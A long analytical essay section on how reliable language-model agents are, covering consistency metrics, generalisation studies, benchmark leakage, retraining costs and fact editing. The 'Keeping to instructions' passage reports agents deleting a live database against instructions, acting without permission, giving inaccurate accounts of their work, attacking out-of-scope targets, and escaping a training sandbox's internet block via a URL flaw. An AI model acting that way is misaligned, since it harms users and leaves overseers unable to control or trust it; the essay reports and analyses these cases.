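An agent that succeeds five times out of five gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula to keep reliability separate from ability, so the score can fall when an agent becomes more useful. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now completes it four times in five, its consistency drops from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^5 rises from 0 to about 33 percent.

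This helps reconcile the study with *One Success Isn't Reliability*, where pass^20 rose steeply. A model that is learning many new tasks will at first do them only sometimes, and that inconsistency lowers its Princeton score. The two studies also tested different models, since the Princeton study ends before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that their study is limited to two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and uses only one harness for each.

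Faulty tests can also make a model look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident. The Princeton researchers left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because they contained errors, such as wrong reference answers. The agents' confidence matched their success much better on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set.

An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programming assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a good assistant, but it is not reliable enough to handle a company's refunds alone.

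### Keeping to instructions

An agent can also break the rules while completing its task, and measures such as pass^k may miss this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in τ-bench, an agent that returns a customer's order without asking her to confirm it can still receive full marks, because the scoring program checks only the final database and whether the agent gave her the right information. Rabanser and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

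Their own tests suggested that this problem was shrinking. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But in September 2026, OpenAI found in internal tests that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than its predecessor in this respect. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after the tests.

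The model sometimes continued tasks without asking for the permission it needed, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts give no rates, so it is unclear how often the model did these things or how large the decline was.

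Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Jain described a trade-off. An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use, but one that learns to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. If so, training that rewards only the finished task could make an agent both more successful and less obedient. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

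The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, in a simulated network with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-6 Astra was more dependable than GPT-5.6 Sol at the business tasks, with a pass^20 of 47 percent compared with 22 percent.

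Developers can try to limit a model with software around it, but these limits may have gaps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September with another OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training. An agent used a flaw in how the system handled web addresses to get around the block and reach a public chatbot. A monitoring program raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

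## Whether models can solve problems unlike their training data

A model can complete a familiar task every time and still fail at an unfamiliar one. Marcus's argument about design depends on the unfamiliar tasks, and it has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a network can only recombine what was in its training data, much as his 1998 network could copy only even numbers, so it will fail at anything really new. In the weak version, models get less accurate as problems become less familiar, and nobody can predict where they will fail.

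Marcus's essays from June 2025 are closer to the weak claim. In the Guardian, he wrote that models often fail when something new takes them beyond their training. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he accepted that networks cope somewhat better than in 1998 when a user's cases differ from the training cases, a problem called distribution shift. But he still called distribution shift the core challenge.

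### Changed names and irrelevant kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The steps of the solution stayed the same, so a pupil who could solve one version should have been able to solve the others.

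Most of the 25 models did worse on the changed versions. The score of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87 to 79 percent, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Small drops like these may be due to chance, because each score comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under its assumptions. The spread of scores among the 50 sets is also weaker evidence than Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. Gemma's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, but its scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. If a model has a 79 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, chance alone will give its scores a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4.1 points.

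Models' accuracy dropped more on harder problems. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, which brings the cost to $18.

The researchers also added clauses to problems that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

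The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number. A pupil might learn the same habit, though, and suspect that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. Marcus, in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, said that nobody could build reliable agents on such a foundation. He added that in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had found a similar vulnerability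 to distracting text.

These models are now outdated, and the newest of them, o1-preview, performed best. Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that misleading details in everyday problems still cause errors, but the best model they tested made few.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers cannot easily control how hard a word problem is, and a model may have been trained on it. Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), therefore used four puzzles that can be made any size.

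- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over one piece.
- In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
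- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The length of the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. The largest of *n* disks can move only when the other *n* − 1 are stacked on the spare peg. If M(*n* − 1) is the number of moves needed to put them there, the player makes M(*n* − 1) moves, then one move with the largest disk, then another M(*n* − 1) moves to put the rest back on top:

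M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1

One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves, because 2 × (2^(*n* − 1) − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1. Eight disks therefore take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

The researchers gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 tries at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. They also tested Claude and DeepSeek models that answer without reasoning first. These matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Both kinds failed every time on large puzzles.

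Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but reasoning models' success rates began to fall sharply at seven or eight. Even a constant risk of error per move would produce a steep fall, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A success rate of 90 percent would drop to about 81, 66, 43 and 19 percent as four disks are added.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but after fewer than 50 with twelve. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first reasoned for longer, but near the point of collapse they reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the complete solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with checker jumping,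 a less familiar puzzle.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of novelty because it appears in many textbooks. When a model solves five disks but fails at eight, the length of the solution matters more than unfamiliarity with the puzzle. In river crossing, a more relevant test, Claude usually went wrong after about four moves of a three-pair puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples with more pairs are rare on the web, but they could not check the training data.

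### The replies to Apple

The most popular reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen (2025) credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and later described the paper as a joke, according to Marcus, who called it "error-ridden". Even so, some of its objections were sound.

One objection is correct. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had been marking models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They dropped those cases and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, those with up to three pairs. The failure at that size was therefore a weakness of particular models.

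Gemini took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their agent throughout, and the crossing takes 99 trips out and 98 back. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, which has few solutions and no such shortcut.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for twelve disks (4,095 moves) but not thirteen (8,191). The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than twelve disks. But the length limit doesn't explain a collapse in accuracy at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning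 paper*.

Lawsen accepts this but thinks the models stopped early when they could have continued. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some unfinished lists, but Shojaee and colleagues also found illegal or wrong moves at around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Lawsen's explanation by asking Gemini for only the next few moves at a time, and it still failed with about eight disks or more. Each request gave only the current position, so the model had to work out the plan again each time, which made the test harder than it looks. Even so, the result makes the length of the answer an unlikely explanation.

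Lawsen also objected that the models can write a program that solves the puzzle. When he asked for one that would print the moves for 15 disks, Claude, o3 and Gemini models nearly always succeeded, though he says he ran few trials. Marcus calls this a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic, and adds that a model might have retrieved the program from the web without understanding it. The programs show that the models had the method available, which matters to anyone who just wants the puzzle solved, but not that a model can carry out the method itself. They are also weak evidence that models can solve new problems, because the program is as well known as the puzzle.

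*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much the software around a model can affect its results. It reports a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, even though models working alone rarely get past five or six disks. The software splits the task into single moves and asks the model for each move several times. It discards suspicious replies and accepts a move once that move leads by a set number of votes. If each reply is right 99 times in 100 and all the wrong replies agree, a required lead of four votes would let through a wrong move only about once in 96 million (99^4 to 1). This shows that a system can reliably carry out a long and familiar procedure, but not that the model can plan a new one, because the researchers divided up the task themselves.

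Some people replied that bigger models might do better. Marcus agrees but objects that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" and then fails with eight. This supports the weak claim, and none of the replies refutes it. Marcus is less convincing when he treats the failure as evidence that reasoning models have reached a limit. The Apple study tested a few models from early 2025 on four puzzles, and Sinha and colleagues later found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,000 additions in one reply.

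### New games

ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of how well machines learn new things, aims to avoid textbook puzzles. Each task in its ARC-AGI-2 test has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on the private tasks, at 20 cents per task.

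*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) attributes much of that year's progress to refinement loops, in which a program repeatedly proposes a solution to a single task, gets feedback and improves it. Some competitive entries were tiny networks with about seven million weights and no pretraining. A network like this learns from the task it is given, so its success can't come from training on web text about similar tasks.

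ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ordinary people can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, keeps only the notes the model writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit in the prompt. The table gives the scores in percent.

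| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra's scores depended more on whether it kept its earlier work than on how much it reasoned. It did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retained reasoning and condensing had a large effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the earlier low scores were therefore due to forgetting rather than the novelty of the games.

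Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and that TNW had made this comparison itself. In the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase. A newer model has since done better.

The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the human test, because people remember their recent thoughts. With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

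Astra's notes also bear on Marcus's claim that language models have no world model. ARC Prize describes the notes as a compact symbolic model of each game. They recorded where objects were and how they interacted, in a shorthand Astra made up, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In the Standard harness, Astra had to work from these notes on later turns, so it evidently could update and consult such a record. Marcus's definition of a world model doesn't specify where the record has to be, though he might object that this one is in the text and not in the network.

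ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, clear goals and a narrow format. Some games are also public, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. The private games would still be new to that model, but they would resemble games it had trained on.

### Unsolved mathematics

The answer to an unsolved mathematics problem cannot be in a model's training data. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected no matter which single line is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, since every edge borders two faces. This is the company's own claim, but the ten results described earlier came with Lean proofs.

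These results are strong evidence against the strong claim, because a model that could only repeat solved problems could not have produced them. Marcus could still answer that the proofs recombine known methods, and that by his definition a new combination of familiar features lies inside the training space. This may be true, but much of human mathematics also combines known methods. And if a problem counts as familiar because a model solved it, no result could refute the claim.

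The weak claim could still be true, because success on some open problems is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and probably published no results for most of them. The model can solve some problems that nobody had solved before, but nobody has shown that they can predict which ones. Testing whether accuracy falls steadily as problems become less familiar would require measuring how different each problem is from the training data, which outsiders can't do while companies keep that data private.

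### Leaked tests

For the same reason, outsiders often cannot tell whether a test problem is new to a model. Test questions leak into training data without any cheating because developers collect text from the web, where people post the questions, discuss them and publish solutions. Even after a developer removes exact copies of a test, a translation or a blog post that explains the answer may remain.

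To look for leakage, a developer can search the training data for long passages from a test. Outsiders can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it continues word for word. If it does, the question was very probably in its training data, but a model that fails to continue the question may still have learned the answer. Researchers can also write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. A model should do about equally well on both sets if it understands the method, but worse on the new one if it has memorised answers.

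GSM1K is a copy of this kind, with new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Its creators keep it private so that it does not leak into training data too. Mirzadeh and colleagues' altered problems serve a similar purpose. Models scored higher on the original problems, and the researchers suggest leakage as one explanation. If leakage was the cause, it affected models very unequally, since Gemma 2 9B lost about eight points on the altered problems and GPT-4o almost none. But slightly harder numbers or chance may also explain a drop.

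A yearly contest provides new questions without anyone having to imitate old ones. Shojaee and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils. People scored higher in 2025, which suggests that the questions were easier, but the models scored lower. A plausible reason is that the 2024 questions had been on the web for longer and had leaked into the training data. But different pupils enter each year, so the 2025 entrants may have been stronger and the questions no easier.

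Marcus cites another test of this kind, LiveCodeBench Pro, as evidence that models fail on unfamiliar problems. It was designed to exclude programming problems that had leaked into training data, and in June 2025 the models solved none of its hard ones. But they may have failed only because the problems were hard. Showing that unfamiliarity was the cause would require comparing their results on equally hard problems that had leaked. A month later, OpenAI's experimental model did well on the new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so newness alone was not enough to make that model fail.

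Leakage has also damaged SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely quoted programming benchmarks. It consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model has to fix each bug, and automated tests check the fix. Because the projects are public, so are the original programmers' fixes. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, calling it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

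OpenAI audited the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82, had tests that reject working repairs. OpenAI also concluded that leading models had trained on some of the problems and solutions. If the faulty tests rejected every repair by someone who had not seen the original, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so there was little room left for real improvement. However, a model that had learned the original repairs could pass even the faulty tests.

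Code can also pass the tests without being good. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Better models could explain the rise, but so could training on the tasks, which come from the history of existing software and which anyone training a new model can now download.

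## Whether keeping a model current requires retraining it

Marcus and other early critics of ChatGPT expected language models to be permanently out of date. In his December 2022 essay, Marcus called them "wicked hard to update". Two months later, in the Salon article *AI chatbots are having their “tulip mania” moment*, the economist Gary Smith and the retired professor Jeffrey Lee Funk described asking who had won the Super Bowl "this year" and getting the winner of the February 2021 game as the answer. They wrote that developers would have to retrain models frequently to keep them current, at enormous expense.

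This claim is partly about the price of retraining and partly about whether anything cheaper would work.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network cannot change one fact as a database changes one entry, because each weight helps to produce many different answers. A network with only two weights already has this problem. Suppose its output is

*w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

and it has learned to give 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. A developer now trains it to give 1 for the input (1, 0) as well. Its output for that input is 0.5, which is too low. The second input is 0, so training leaves *w*₂ alone and raises *w*₁ to 1. The network now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has risen to 1.5.

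Weights of 1 and 0 would fit both examples. Training that alternates between the two examples reaches those weights, but training on the new example alone never does, because fitting that example doesn't require lowering *w*₂.

Researchers call a large loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a small network trained on sums containing a 1 lost the ability to do them after it was trained on sums containing a 2. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples with the new ones. Large networks have more room for new facts but can still forget. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, facts about invented cities displaced facts about real ones.

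### Stated and effective cutoffs

ChatGPT's training data mostly ended in September 2021, about 14 months before its release. Developers now leave a much shorter gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026. The table gives the developers' own dates, with each gap counted from the end of the cutoff month.

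| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 months |

Even the shortest of these gaps would not have helped with Marcus's question about who owned Twitter, because Elon Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, only 34 days before ChatGPT came out.

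A stated cutoff can also be misleading. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. In those subjects it would have been 19 months out of date at its release. Google probably trained an older model further on newer text instead of starting again, though the company does not say so. A newer version number does not guarantee newer knowledge either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives the same March cutoff for a model from July.

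Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, proposed a way to measure how current a model is. They define its effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, measured each model's perplexity on every version, and took the month with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

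The training data of RedPajama, an open model from 2023, included a copy of Wikipedia from that March, but the model best matched Wikipedia as it was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in the training data were versions from before 2023. Many of these old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A new crawl collects many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

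The Pythia models, by contrast, matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which was the version in their training data. The data contained three copies of it, enough to outweigh the older versions. Models trained on the same data without duplicates matched an earlier date, and less sharply. Some staleness therefore comes from how developers mix their data, and they can reduce it by repeating the newest version of a source more often.

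These models are several years old, and developers of newer ones may clean their data better. But the danger that Cheng and colleagues describe remains. Someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 may get the rules for 2022.

### What retraining costs

Most of the computation in training is multiplication and addition. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way to the prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in all:

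operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many current models use only some of their weights for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 35 percent of that rate and rents for $2 an hour. It then performs about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training run takes about 9.5 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million.

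Updating the same model with 0.2 trillion new tokens takes a hundredth of the computation. That is a realistic number of new tokens for one month, since *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) reports between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens of English text from each monthly crawl after filtering. A developer might add the same amount of old text to limit forgetting.

| | From scratch | New text only | New and old text |
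|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 9.5 million | 95,000 | 190,000 |
| Cost | $19 million | $190,000 | $380,000 |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 40 days | 10 hours | 19 hours |

Twelve monthly updates with old text would cost about $4.6 million a year, and training from scratch every month would cost about $229 million.

These assumptions give estimates close to the figures developers have reported. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by this method should take 2.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pretraining. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the method gives 30.1 million chip-hours, and Meta reported 30.8 million. DeepSeek estimated that all of V3's training stages cost $5.6 million, also assuming $2 per chip-hour, but left out earlier research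 and experiments.

Published estimates for leading models are higher and depend on what they include. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in chip wear and electricity, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $78 million from cloud rental prices. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading system, much of it on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of released models. A developer who trains the same kind of model again does not have to repeat all those experiments.

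Smith and Funk were right that building a leading model is very expensive, but updating one with new text could cost about a fiftieth as much as a new training run. Changing a model's weights can undo some of its post-training, so the developer may also have to repeat part of that and test the model for safety again. The table leaves out this important expense, and developers have not published figures for it.

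### When documents and memory disagree

Web search gives a model current information without changing its weights, and most leading models can now use it. A new fact becomes available as soon as somebody publishes it and a search engine indexes it.

Looking facts up instead of retraining the model adds a cost to each question. Salon cited an estimate that using language models in search would take at least four or five times as much computing per query. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens, giving GPT-6 Astra 10,000 tokens of web pages costs 10 cents, plus the cost of the search itself. At 10 cents each, about 1.9 million questions would cost as much as the $190,000 update. The comparison is rough because it sets OpenAI's price against the cost of an update, but facts that millions of people ask about may be cheaper to keep in the weights.

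Search also fails if the model does not use it. A model that learned a minister's name in training may confidently give that name after she has resigned, because it has no sign that she has left. The signals of ignorance that researchers have found, such as an unfamiliar name, are missing in this case.

If the model does search, the document may contradict what it learned in training. Always following the document would be a bad rule, since web pages contain errors. Suppose documents are right 95 percent of the time and the model's memory of a stable fact, such as a river's length, is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, only the document is right in 9.5 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.10), and only memory is right in 4.5 percent (0.90 × 0.05). When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the document about 68 percent of the time. For a fact that changes often,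 such as who holds an office, memory might be right only 60 percent of the time, which would raise the document's share to about 93 percent. The model therefore needs to estimate how quickly a subject changes as well as how reliable the page is.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou of Stanford tested how models respond to documents containing false information. They asked models more than a thousand questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. In more than 60 percent of cases, the models replaced their own correct answer with the false one in the document. They did so less often when the altered answer was wildly implausible, and more often when they were less confident in their original answer. This pattern is broadly sensible, but the models relied on the documents too much. The models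 tested are now old, and current ones may weigh evidence better.

Models also sometimes reject correct information they are given. Without an internet connection, Gemini 3 treated Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025 as a trick. Training models to resist false documents may make this error more common, but models trained to accept corrections may be easier to mislead.

Some knowledge is also hard to look up piece by piece. A programmer who moves to a new version of a software library has to change many small habits. A model can search for the name of one function, but it may not search for the dozens of others it learned from older versions.

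### Continued pretraining with old text

Li and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest public test of regular updates. They trained models with one billion and three billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of web text, from May 2013 to July 2024. They first trained each model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on the later collections in order, using about 2.9 billion tokens from each in the longer runs.

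For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch at intervals of about two years, each on text from all the months up to that point. To score each month, they used the most recent of these models.

Without replay, the updated models did well on each new month but forgot older ones. On past months, the three-billion-parameter model's perplexity was on average about 9 percent higher than that of a model trained at the end on all the months. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, only partly reduced the forgetting, as did penalising changes to weights that mattered for older text.

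Replay worked much better. On general web text, the best compromise was to use new text for half of each month's tokens and split the other half equally among all earlier months. By the last month, each earlier month supplied less than half a percent of the tokens. The researchers also reduced the largest permitted change to the weights from month to month. With both measures, the updated model matched the retrained series on old text and did better on current text, because the retrained models could be up to two years old.

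The updates took 0.44 trillion tokens, while the seven retrained models took 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as much computation. The difference depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. On the same basis, retraining from scratch every month would have taken about 43 times as much as the updates.

Replay did not always help. On current documentation for PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, the method that worked best for general web text had a perplexity about 7 percent higher than the model trained at the end, while updating without replay did about as well as that model. Most of the replayed text came from before PyTorch existed or described old versions of it. Replay did help with NumPy, an older and more stable library, and with questions about mathematics.

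Models retained facts in Wikipedia better than web text in general, even without replay. They often did best on Wikipedia facts from a given month only after training on text from several years later. Li and colleagues suggest that later crawls repeat much of the same information, so the model keeps training on it.

No updating method beat retraining on every test. On a set of 22 general tasks, the retrained model scored 50.6, slightly higher than the best updating methods, which scored about 50. The updated models may have scored lower because they had learned so much from the text of a single month in 2013. The results suggest that regular updating is practical for large models, but they cannot establish it, because the models tested were tiny by current standards and had no post-training. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text on changing subjects, not whether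 they answered questions about those subjects correctly.

### Editing single facts

A developer who wants to correct one fact could try to find the weights responsible and change only those. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues proposed a method for this, called ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 used a fact. The researchers gave the model text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the network's original activity at one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name was the most effective way to recover the answer.

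ROME treats the weights at such a place as a table *W* that turns one pattern of numbers into another. A pattern *k* stands for the subject, and *Wk* is the pattern from which later layers obtain the fact. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the method works out a pattern *v* that makes the model answer "Rome", and then changes the table so that *k* produces *v*. In its simplest form, the new table is

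*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. For any other subject, with the pattern *j*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times (*k*ᵀ*j*)/(*k*ᵀ*k*), which measures how much the two patterns overlap. If they have nothing in common, the edit does not affect the other subject at all. (The full method also uses a large sample of ordinary text to reduce the disturbance to common patterns.)

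The patterns usually overlap a little. Suppose the overlap is 0.02, so that an edit shifts another fact's output by 2 percent of a full change. A thousand unrelated edits of the same size would together shift it by roughly √1000 × 0.02, or 63 percent of a full change. MEMIT, a later method by Meng and colleagues, spreads changes over several layers and made 10,000 edits at once. But when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly, the models first forgot gradually and then broke down abruptly.

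Even a successful edit may leave related facts out of date. When a country gets a new prime minister, for example, the prime minister's spouse and the occupant of the official residence change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues used 5,000 edits to test whether editing methods also update such related facts. The methods often left the related answers unchanged or inconsistent, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

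*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also questions the reported success rates. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token while checking its predictions, which made the task much easier. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, the average success rate fell from 96.8 to 38.5 percent. The editing methods also failed badly after only 1,000 consecutive edits.

AlphaEdit, a method from late 2024, restricts each change in a model's weights to directions that barely affect a sample of its existing knowledge, and it works better than earlier methods when there are many edits. It more directly addresses the problem of edits disturbing other facts than that of updating facts that depend on the edited one. A company with a few thousand corrections can also store them in a searchable database, where people can inspect and reverse them. Editing may be more useful where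 a model has to work without text added to its prompt.

### Learning after release

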